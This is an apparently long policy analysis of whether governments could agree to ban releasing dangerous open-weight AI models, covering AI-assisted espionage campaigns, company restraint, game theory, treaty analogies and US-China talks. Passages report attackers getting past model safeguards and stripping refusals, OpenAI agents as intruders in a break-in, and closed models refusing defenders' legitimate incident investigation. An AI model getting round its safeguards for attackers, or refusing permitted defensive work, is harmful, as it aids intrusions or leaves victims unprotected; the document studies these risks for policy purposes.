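CAISI remarks that anyone who runs GLM-5.2 on their own machines can get around its safeguards, however well they withstand hostile prompts. This is the closest any of the warnings comes to a finding about openness itself. It is a sound reason to expect some added risk, but it doesn't show how much. Some of the other warnings concern a different danger. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which puts the people who use those agents at risk whether or not DeepSeek releases its weights.

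Nearly all this evidence is about hacking, and the number of biological questions a model refuses is a poor measure of whether its answers would help anyone make a weapon.

### Attacks that used open models

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike described the best-known case, in which a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda used AI agents against foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecom providers. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says DeepSeek and another commercial model were involved. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. The headline of Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting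 tool* (2026) gives 140 compromised targets. These figures probably count different things, and nine is the safer one for intrusions that went beyond a first foothold.

CrowdStrike had not seen this group use AI tools before, and the group's list of targets grew when it did, which is reasonable evidence that the agents helped. It is less clear whether open weights helped. ARTEX, the program that directed the agents, can apparently also work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Help Net Security does not report whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own computers or bought access from a provider. If it bought access from DeepSeek itself, a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. A human operator also stayed in charge, giving instructions in Chinese when decisions were needed.

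Price may have mattered more than openness. In another October report, on four further groups, CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such campaigns is the token budget, not engineering skill (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). In one intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, the intrusion would have cost roughly $1,200 with Opus and $17 with DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because the DeepSeek version used is unknown and CrowdStrike counted only input tokens. AISI used the prices that developers charge for their own services, so DeepSeek could keep selling access just as cheaply under a ban on releasing weights.

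The same four groups mostly used Anthropic's Claude, a closed model, along with DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. All four got past the safeguards. Cisco's Talos researchers also found that hackers of every skill level mostly used closed models (Axios, *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

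These cases are evidence against the idea that attackers depend on open weights today, but they cannot show what share of attacks involve open-weight models. Talos studied material from machines running products such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it would naturally find people using closed models. Misuse of a closed service is also easier to detect. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and spyware vendors misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except in one distillation case, none had used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable and could include only what it had detected, but they suggest that controlling access can keep the most capable models away from at least some attackers.

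The attackers' software, ARTEX, shows how little a developer can do after release. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies kept circulating, and iTnews mentions a commercial edition.

### What companies have held back

Several companies have already limited what they publish.

| Company | Model | What the company held back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | published the weights of a model weaker than its best |
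| Meta | Muse Spark | kept the weights, while still publishing smaller models |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | delayed the weights for two weeks |
| Tencent | Hy4 | reduced cyber abilities before release |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | reduced cyber abilities before release |
| Alibaba | latest flagship Qwen | kept the weights |

Z.ai said in August that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would test the model and strengthen its controls before publishing the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped evaluate the model, and Z.ai then released all 320 billion parameters under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which make organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting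 flaws. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with this level of hacking skill.

Ding and Anderson reported in November that Tencent and Moonshot had instead reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks while improving their ability to defend against them. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that leaving material on cyber offence out of a model's training makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, though no method removes the risk completely. This should last longer than refusal training, because someone who strips out a model's refusals can use any skill it learned but would still have to teach it the skills it never learned. Ding and Anderson cite no independent test of how much ability Tencent and Moonshot removed.

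Alibaba had already kept one Qwen model closed and opened the next in the summer, so its latest decision may not be its last.

### Profit, state pressure and safety

Each company could have acted to earn more, to satisfy its government or to prevent harm. The Trump administration encourages open weights, so official pressure does not explain the American companies' restrictions, including Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. Profit and safety are harder to tell apart. Meta's tests for dangerous abilities support a safety motive, but a company that has spent heavily on a model also has a commercial reason to keep it closed. OpenAI's safety limits on gpt-oss also protected its paid service. Meta's next decision could help to separate the two motives. Safety would be the better explanation if Meta publishes Muse Spark once its safety researchers have a lasting fix, and profit would be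 if it waits until a newer model has made Muse Spark worthless to sell.

Profit best explains Alibaba's decision to withhold weights. The company was already seeking a share of what others earn by hosting its models, and withholding the weights lets it keep all of that income. China's draft export rules give it little reason to withhold them, since an open release would get an automatic licence.

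Profit is a poor explanation for why Tencent and Moonshot made their models worse at some tasks, because doing so seldom increases sales. State pressure and concern about safety are both plausible explanations. The draft rules prohibit the export of certain malicious-code technology, and officials are less likely to apply the prohibition to a general model if its developer has reduced its malicious-code abilities. In early November, an official at China's economic planning agency also said that the country would build security measures into the development process. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave a safety reason when he said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological abilities, would reach a point where they could do harm. Tencent's action would look the same whether he or the ministry had prompted it.

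The dates also don't show whether Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 on its own judgement. The delay came two months before the draft appeared, but the commerce ministry had already consulted the company about restricting foreign access, so Z.ai knew what officials were considering. Outsiders have few other ways to find out. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies. Z.ai had published a list of the flaws that GLM-5.3 found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Beijing evidently has some say in what a company discloses, and may well have some in what it releases.

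A company's motive for withholding a model matters for a treaty because it determines what could reverse the decision. A company that withholds a model for profit may publish the next one to win customers back, while one acting under state pressure will publish if the state wants it to. Without a rule, other governments can't rely on either company to keep withholding its models.

The decisions partly bear out the first prediction. Companies in both countries have begun to hold back their strongest models or the most dangerous abilities, though no law requires it. Z.ai is the main exception, because it published GLM-5.3 after judging it the best model available on a test of finding flaws. Of the companies in the table, only Alibaba and Meta kept a whole model back, and Meta still publishes others. A government can still have widely used open models when companies hold back their strongest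 ones, because the strongest model is not always the most popular. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, advanced the open-weight frontier when it came out. But according to CAISI, a month later people had downloaded it from Hugging Face less than 5 percent as often as they had gpt-oss at the same age. If influence comes from use, Washington and Beijing could pursue it with models below a high threshold.

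### Whether defenders need open models

Computer security defenders have the best reason to object to that conclusion. They often use the same skills as attackers to find flaws and trace intrusions, and safeguards cannot easily distinguish the two groups. The clearest example is Hugging Face, whose staff investigated the July break-in with GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Running the model privately had another advantage that nobody could have known about then. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, so an investigator using OpenAI's service would have sent evidence to the company responsible.

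Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in tests by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier work.

Supporters of a ban can answer that defenders do not need public weights if they can get access to models by having their identity checked. OpenAI and Anthropic already give registered organisations access to their most capable models, and AISI sees the months before open models catch up as time for such defenders to prepare. This would help a bank or ministry that has registered in advance, but it would do less for a small company that discovers a break-in at night. After the American order of June 2026, a foreign defender also could not be sure that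 the access would last. Giving weights privately to vetted security teams would meet most of these objections, but somebody would have to decide which teams qualify in each country that signed.

The Hugging Face case is also weak support for the defenders' argument. Its staff used GLM-5.2, which was already public and which CAISI's tests put four months behind the best closed models. A limit that applied only to more capable models would still have let them use it. They would need a stronger model only if attacks by better models became harder to trace, which has not happened so far. The Russian security company Kaspersky studied a separate AI-run campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America and found that the attackers' agents left familiar signs on the victims' machines. Only the speed had changed, with the attackers taking three to four days to go from installing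 the agent to controlling the network's administrator accounts.

Defenders who have automated their response will have an advantage in speed, and many of them will want to use a model they can run themselves. A ban on releasing models above a threshold of dangerous ability would do these defenders little harm if Tencent and Moonshot can really reduce a model's ability to attack without weakening it for defence. If the two abilities prove inseparable, the ban would cover every model strong enough to help these defenders.

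## Whether a ban could hold with some producers outside it

If the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates stopped their companies from publishing a dangerous model, a company in a country outside the ban could still post a comparable one. Anyone could then download it, including people in the countries that joined the ban. Those countries would have given up users and influence without protecting anyone.

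### Why one publisher is enough

Keeping dangerous weights out of circulation is what economists call a weakest-link good, where everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, because a single publisher can supply the whole world. A sea wall is another example when each household maintains one stretch of it. Cuts in carbon emissions, by contrast, add up, so one country's cut helps a little whatever the others do.

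Free-riding is less of a problem for a ban on releasing weights than for a climate treaty. A country can benefit from other countries' emission cuts while making none, but a producer that publishes dangerous weights loses the benefit of a world without them. Each producer therefore has a good reason to comply if all of them think the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. But if even one disagrees, the others cannot make up for it by being stricter.

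A ban would only need to include states whose companies can build a model above the threshold. Qatar or Chile, for example, could stay out today without weakening it. But reaching a given capability gets cheaper every year, so a ban that began with two or three essential members would soon need more.

No court could compel those members to comply. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that treaties without an outside enforcer achieve little when many countries share the resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, argues that such a treaty needs to ensure that no country gains by staying out, no member gains by ignoring its duties, and members want to carry out any punishment they threaten. In his model, deterring countries from staying out is the harder task, since a threat strong enough to do that also deters members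 from cheating. He finds that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though what counts as small depends on the problem. Having few essential members would therefore help a release ban, if they could find a threat they were willing to carry out.

### Two states and one choice

In a simple example, two states each have a company that could publish a dangerous model. When one company publishes, its state gains 3 units of users, income and influence, and the other state loses 2 units because some of those users would have been its own. Once either company has published, each state suffers harm h from misuse. A second publication adds no harm, because everybody already has the weights.

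| What the two states do | Payoff | h = 0.5 | h = 2 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither publishes | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One publishes alone: the publisher | 3 − h | 2.5 | 1 | −2 |
| One publishes alone: the other state | −h − 2 | −2.5 | −4 | −7 |
| Both publish | 1 − h each | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

When h is below 1, both states do better if both publish than if neither does, so neither would want a ban.

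When h is between 1 and 3, both states would prefer a ban that held. If h is 2, for example, each state gets 0 under a ban and −1 if both publish. But if one state keeps the ban, the other can get 1 by breaking it. If one breaks it, the other loses 4 by holding back and only 1 by publishing too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better to publish no matter what the other does, so both end up at −1.

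When h is above 3, a state no longer gains by breaking a ban that the other is keeping. With h at 5, breaking it leaves the state at −2 instead of 0. But if it expects the other to publish, it still does better to publish (−4) than to hold back (−7), because the harm comes either way. So the ban holds only if each state trusts the other to keep it. In this example, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 3/h likely to do the same, which is 60 percent when h is 5 and 30 percent when h is 10.

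If a third producer will publish an equally dangerous model regardless, both states suffer h whatever they do, and each still gains 3 by publishing. The ban therefore fails at every value of h, even a catastrophic one.

The numbers are invented. Different numbers would move the boundaries but leave the same three ranges, as long as the publisher gains more from publishing than the rival loses.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. In their model, too, as two states' fear of catastrophe rises, they move from a race to a situation in which a pause depends on trust. If the fear rises further, each state pauses even if the other keeps racing, because its own racing would add to the danger. In the release example, no level of fear gives a state this reason to hold back once the other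 has published, because the harm is already complete, so a release ban is in this respect more fragile than a pause in development.

### Where governments place themselves

No government has quantified the harm, so each one's position on it can only be inferred from what its officials say and do. The Trump administration treats today's open models as if h were below 1. Kratsios calls existential risk an ideological fixation, and the August testing framework reportedly exempts open models.

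China's draft export rules include automatic licences for open release, which suggests that officials think h is below 1 for most large models. The rules' prohibitions on malicious-code tools and on techniques for making pathogens more dangerous suggest that officials think h is much higher for those.

France is probably in the middle range for the most advanced models. Macron wants to keep them from authoritarian regimes, which means he thinks their spread is harmful, but he is also raising money for a company that benefits from publishing its weights. India's guidelines put innovation ahead of restraint, which suggests a low h for the models its own companies build, but its request for Mythos shows that officials take the strongest closed models seriously. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates accepted at Seoul that some models could pose severe risks, though neither has a model close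 to that level.

None of these governments has said that any model now available for download is above 1, let alone 3. MIRI fears systems well above 3, but nobody has built them. An agreed ban would therefore have to cover future models, and each state would have to believe that the others would judge those models as it did.

### Where the example misleads

The example gives both states the same h, but real states will differ. If one puts h at 5 and the other at 2, the second has reason to break the ban. The first, expecting this, has reason to publish as well. The ban then depends on the state that fears misuse least, and making the other state more afraid of it would not help.

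It also treats another country's release as a loss, which fits the United States and China but not most of the world. Countries that adapt other people's models gain from each release, so they would prefer a ban only if h were high or they were compensated.

Companies rather than states publish model weights, and they weigh the harms differently. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that a developer gains users and complementary products from open release while strangers bear much of the harm from misuse, so it may publish when its country would prefer that it didn't. He adds that a company that earns money from controlled access may instead withhold more than society would choose. The example also can't explain why China would prohibit some exports without waiting for other countries to do the same. The most likely reason is that a country gains far less than 3 units from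 publishing a tool for making malware.

Finally, the states choose only once, whereas companies release new models every few months. If the states chose again with each generation, each could threaten to publish from then on if the other broke the ban. With h at 2, breaking it would gain a state 1 unit now and lose it 1 in every later generation, so the threat would deter a state that valued each generation at least half as much as the one before. With h at 1.5, the state would have to value each generation at least three quarters as much as the one before. Barrett argues that such threats are weak because, after a violation, both states would do better to restore the ban than to go on punishing each other, so the violator can expect forgiveness. Carrying out this threat would also mean publishing more dangerous models, which would harm countries that had not broken the ban.

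### What a few months are worth

Outsiders usually trail the leaders, unlike the one in the example, which had an equally dangerous model at once. If an outsider reaches the same ability several months later, a ban among the leaders delays its open release only by those months. By AISI's estimate for hacking, a ban that left out Z.ai or Moonshot would cause a delay of four to seven months.

Commey's paper models the value of such a delay. Selected defenders receive a new AI model early and need time to turn it into protection, while well-resourced attackers try to get a substitute by theft, distillation or buying access. If defenders finish at an average rate μ per year, attackers succeed at a rate λ, and the public release comes after τ years, the chance that defenders finish before either event is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)). In this formula, τ can also be the time until a producer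 outside the ban releases a model.

Commey assumes, for illustration, that defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. A four-month delay then gives defenders about a 50 percent chance of being ready, and a seven-month delay about 63 percent. If defenders need a year on average, these chances fall to about 25 and 35 percent. Nobody has measured these rates, so the results show only how much the chance of being ready depends on the defenders' speed.

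The delay therefore helps most when defenders can act quickly, as they often can with software flaws. Amodei estimates that a defence against a new virus would take years, so a few months' warning would help little. If a producer outside the ban were close behind, the ban would do more against hacking than against biological weapons, the danger most people cite when they call for a ban.

The value of a ban also depends on whom it delays. In Commey's baseline, a well-resourced attacker has a 61 percent chance of finding a substitute within a year even if nobody publishes the weights, and a typical defender has a 50 percent chance. Publication helps both of them less than it helps amateurs, who have almost no other way to get a substitute. A ban would mainly hold back people with little skill or money, some of whom could not run the largest models themselves anyway. Commey notes that Moonshot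 recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, though amateurs could rent access from a company that has them.

In exchange for these months, the members would lose users to the outsider. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that if the United States stopped its own open releases, it would probably not slow China but would push developers everywhere towards Chinese models. That is a strong objection to an American ban, but a much weaker one to a ban that included China and left out a smaller producer with less advanced models.

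Members might also lengthen the delay by depriving the outsider of models to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a follower six months behind the leader that gets 81 percent of its initial progress from knowledge spreading from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements. A release ban would not stop the leaders' research, and the outsider could still distill models sold through an API, so the extra delay would probably be smaller.

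Gan also argues that a pause in development lasts only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance, and that this time shrinks as computing power grows. In his example, cooperation stays worthwhile for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. A release ban that allowed training to continue would leave a member almost no time to respond, because a rival could publish a finished model within minutes. The longer the ban had lasted, the stronger that model would be. The member could publish its own model just as fast, which would recover some users, but the rival's weights could not be recalled.

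### What inspectors could see

Inspectors could easily detect a release, because it has to be public to reach its users. Any signatory could download a suspect model and test it without entering a foreign laboratory. A violator could post the weights under a false name and blame a thief, but testers could compare the model's answers with those of the company's own service, and the company would have to explain how it lost the files. Governments would find it harder to agree on whether a model had crossed the ban's threshold, because testers who examine a model more thoroughly will find more of its dangerous abilities. Two governments could therefore test the same weights and disagree about whether anyone had broken the ban.

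Detection would also come too late. Inspectors who notice that uranium is missing may still have time to act before anyone builds a bomb, but by the time they notice that weights have been published, people will already have copied them. Preventing a violation would require testing the strongest models before release, and the signatories would have to accept one another's testers or share results. Inspectors would again need access to the companies, which China's draft export rules could make difficult.

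Private transfer is much harder to detect. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fit on a portable drive. A government could pass a model to an ally, or a company could deliver one to a foreign customer, without any public sign. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that checks on public AI products would miss hidden uses such as cyberattack operations. A ban that covered only publication would not need to detect private transfers, but each transfer creates another copy that someone could steal or post.

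Theft is a separate problem, because a state could gain from a rival's stolen weights without breaking any promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests security strong enough to keep weights inside a data centre, close monitoring of that centre by inspectors, whistleblower programmes and interviews. Such security would reduce theft and help show whether a leak was deliberate. But it would cost far more than watching public websites, and few signatories would welcome foreign inspectors in the buildings where their best models run.

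The simplest ban on releasing weights would be easy to monitor but would not cover private transfers or theft. A ban that covered them would need some of the intrusive inspection that makes a cap on training hard to accept.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals such as CFCs, is the usual example of a treaty that nearly every country joined and kept. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of its success to a ban on trade between members and non-members in the chemicals and products containing them. Members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have benefited members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to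 Fail* adds that each new member shrank the market for those outside, until they had little choice but to join.

The members of a release ban could similarly refuse to host, buy or build on open models from countries outside it. But weights cross borders without passing through customs, and a company can run a model inside a product without telling anyone. Distillation, in which a new model is trained on a banned model's answers, would be even harder to police. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators faced much the same problem with goods made using CFCs but no longer containing them. They had planned to ban these goods too, but gave up because experts found it unworkable.

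The market would also work against a release ban. Each producer that joined would leave the remaining publisher with more users, since people who wanted strong open weights would have nowhere else to go. The Montreal Protocol had the opposite effect, because each country that joined left non-members with fewer customers. In the example, a state gets 2 units more when it publishes alone than when both publish. Signatories could reduce the temptation to break the ban by allowing the release of strong models below the threshold, since a defector would then win fewer users. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the first defector's gain as a key test of how stable an agreement on AI development would be.

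Members could make stronger threats over goods they do control, mainly chips and cloud services. These would work on the Gulf states but would be weaker against China, because Washington already withholds the most advanced chips from it. Washington could still offer to sell China more. According to Commey, a January 2026 rule moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review for eligible Chinese buyers. Offering easier review if China limited its releases of model weights would be a real incentive, but Americans who see chip restrictions as the main brake on Chinese AI would object strongly.

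Poorer countries joined the Montreal Protocol partly because a fund covered their extra cost of complying. Rich members had contributed $2.27 billion to it by July 2007. India, which had planned to expand its use of CFCs, at first resisted joining. A similar fund could buy computing time and API access for countries that lose open models. But the ozone fund paid for a one-time change of equipment, while access to a model has to be paid for every month. If the rich members stopped paying, a poor member would have neither the service nor the weights.

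Substitutes did the most to make the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs hold. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty that ended their CFC sales also created a market for their new products. In AI, the nearest substitute for published weights is paid access to hosted models, and the companies best placed to sell it are mostly American. A ban would move many of Moonshot's and Z.ai's foreign users to those companies, because Moonshot and Z.ai lack the chips to serve the world themselves.

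Governments also agreed about the benefits. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites a 1988 US government study that estimated the Montreal Protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion and its costs at $21 billion. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if no other country had acted. The United States could therefore justify making the cuts alone, and could lead without first having to trust other countries. No state is in that position with dangerous weights, because holding back alone prevents nothing once a comparable model is public.

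A smaller treaty is a closer parallel. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to stop hunting fur seals at sea. In return, Canada and Japan received a share of the skins that the other two took on land. According to FAO, a party that could not settle a violation could give notice and end the whole treaty within nine months, which was a strong threat because every party would have lost. A release ban among a few producers could work similarly, with payments to those who gave up most. But if the seal treaty had ended, its parties could later have made a new one to protect the remaining seals, whereas a new release ban could not recall weights already published.

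### Restraint in exchange for access

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members that forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections have a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers it recognises promise to work towards disarmament. A release ban could make a similar offer by promising states that gave up publishing weights access to strong models through an API.

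The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived although some states capable of building a bomb are outside it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A ban on releasing weights could not survive the same exceptions, because a state that publishes a model's weights gives them to everyone, whereas none of these countries gave everyone else a bomb. Compliance is also easier to check for nuclear weapons, because making one takes rare material that inspectors can weigh.

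Access can also help a state build what it promised not to build. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. API access has the same weakness, since a customer can distill the model it pays to use. A provider could detect and block large-scale distillation, but states that suspected this was an excuse to cut off access would call the block a breach of the bargain.

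For much ordinary work, such as translation or writing software, API access would be a good replacement for weights. It could even be better for a small country without the chips to run a large model. It would not suit users who must keep data on their own machines, or teams that publish their own adapted models. After closed models refused to help Hugging Face, Commey proposed that providers offer emergency access to security teams. The provider would identify each team in advance, isolate its work and keep a tamper-evident log. That would deal with refusals, but the team would still be sending evidence of an attack to an outside company.

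The main obstacle is that the provider's government can withdraw access, as the United States did in June 2026. The American government does not accept this risk for itself. Commey reports that a national-security memorandum from the same month tells agencies to prevent any vendor from unilaterally disabling or materially altering their mission systems, and lets them adapt open-source systems where ordinary commercial access is unsuitable. France or India could ask for the same protection.

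A written guarantee of access would depend on the government that gave it keeping its word. A stronger guarantee would place copies of each withheld model in guarded data centres in several member countries, under an agreement that let local users continue if the provider's government cut them off. Each host country would have something close to its own weights, without the right to publish them. But each new site would give thieves another place to steal the weights, and a single theft followed by publication would make the ban ineffective for that model. The signatories would have to weigh that risk against the distrust that would result if Washington or Beijing could cut off access.

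## Limits short of a ban that producers might accept

A government that would refuse a general ban on releasing weights might still accept a rule that allows most releases. Such a rule could require notice, testing or a fixed delay before release, prohibit the release of models with specified dangerous abilities, or apply only above a threshold that no existing open model reaches. Less demanding rules also tend to provide less protection.

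### Notice before release

Under a notice rule, a developer would tell its government before publishing the weights of a powerful model, and that government would tell the others. The state would give up little beyond its companies' ability to surprise competitors. In return, defenders everywhere could start fixing the flaws the model might find, and official testers could start work before the weights were public. Moonshot gave this kind of warning voluntarily. According to Scientific American, it unveiled Kimi K3 ten days before the planned release of the weights, which gave British and American testers time to publish their findings. But CAISI took about three weeks after release to assess GLM-5.2, so ten days' notice would often be too short.

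The proposals now before governments cover AI incidents, not the release of weights. In September the United States suggested that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. These notices would come after something had gone wrong, but they would need much the same reporting systems as limits on releases. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says each government would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

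China's registration system and the EU's duty to notify the Commission of large training runs already provide some of the domestic rules needed to cover releases. The United States has nothing similar for open models, which its August testing framework reportedly exempts. The United States proposed the incident channel but would have the most to build if the two countries extended it to releases.

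### Testing before release

A testing rule could require states to exchange methods, to test their own companies' models and share the results, or to let foreign testers examine a model before publication. The third would be the largest concession, because foreign testers would see unpublished weights and might report what they learned to a rival. All three would give governments better evidence about a model while they could still act on it.

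Amodei's call for mandatory tests is the best-known American proposal. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers would share more capable models only after showing that those models were safe enough. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange evaluation methods, but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Her condition would rule out requiring Chinese companies to pass a test written by American officials.

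AI governance researchers Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (The Wire China, 2026) that open models suit rival governments because neither would have to trust the other's account of them. Governments couldn't check a model this way before its publication, but the prospect of a later check would discourage false reports. If Beijing certified a model as harmless and the developer published it, American testers could repeat the tests the next day.

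It is less clear who would run the tests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices that help govern frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation or release decisions. In China, authority is similarly spread across the ministries, the internet regulator and the security services. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the last official ones before 2026, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent mostly political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into trade. A testing agreement would need people with similar expertise on both sides.

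### A fixed delay

A fixed delay would require a developer to wait a set time between first offering a model to customers and publishing its weights. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a rule between governments, though Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3 and Mistral about three with Large 4. Its attraction is that officials would only have to compare two dates, rather than judge how dangerous a model was.

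Short delays would achieve little. By Commey's formula, with the rates he assumed for illustration, defenders would have about a 9 percent chance of being ready after two weeks, less than 20 percent after 30 days and about 40 percent after three months. But a three-month delay would be expensive for a company short of chips. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. During a long wait, Moonshot would lose the customers it could not serve to American companies with more chips. China would therefore give up more than the United States under the same rule.

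### Named abilities

States could instead agree on a list of abilities and forbid the publication of any model that has them to a dangerous degree. They would have to withhold some of their strongest models, but this would keep models good at dangerous tasks from people who could not build them.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) report in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that Triolo thinks the US and Chinese governments could define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, model theft and use by non-state actors. Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group and shared standards for high-risk open models, and possibly move to red lines for open and closed models later. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

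Amodei's example, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, would not limit releases. Nearly every state has already promised in the Biological Weapons Convention not to make such weapons by any means. A state could sign his ban and keep publishing models that would help a terrorist make them. To affect open weights, the agreement would have to forbid publishing any model that gives substantial help in making these weapons, whatever its developer intended.

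The main difficulty is deciding what counts as substantial help. Biology is probably the easier case politically, because few businesses need a model that can modify a virus. Hacking is harder because companies want models that find flaws in their own software, and nobody has yet confirmed that developers can remove only the skills attackers need.

### A threshold above today's open models

On paper, the least demanding rule would cover only models more advanced than any now available for download, so no company would have to withdraw or change anything. Each state would give up the right to publish such models in the future, and its rivals would promise the same before any of them had one to protect. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this to the two governments, although China's draft and the EU's law both contain thresholds that states could raise and adopt jointly.

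A limit based on model size would have to be set above Kimi K3, which The Wire China describes as an open-weight model. Such a limit would allow a model nearly nine times the size of GLM-5.3 and far better at hacking. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would have the same weakness. A limit based on ability would track the danger better, but open developers might soon reach one set at the level of today's best closed models, so states would have to agree on the tests quickly.

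### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Only one official channel connects the two largest producers, the United States and China. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would seek best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Taken literally, that aim applies most to open weights.

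By September the American plans had changed. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cites a source briefed on the planning, who said Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and alleged Chinese distillation, and had floated asking companies in both countries to "police themselves". The source also said American officials worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Chinese officials wanted the talks to succeed and saw them as a major result of the coming summit.

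The first exchange took place in New York around 20 September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes it as part of trade consultations. Xi then visited Washington, and on 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on "risks and benefits", as quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports nearly the same account from China's foreign ministry, which described talks on risks and benefits, a channel for incidents, and another round in November.

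Bessent described the agenda more fully in a speech shortly before he left for China. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a matching account. This is the closest either government has come to making release a subject of negotiation, but he spoke of sharing methods, not of requiring anyone to pass a test.

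Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, though VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. The Chinese summary included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The meeting may have replaced the November round of the dialogue, since neither government appears to have announced a separate one. The two leaders are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

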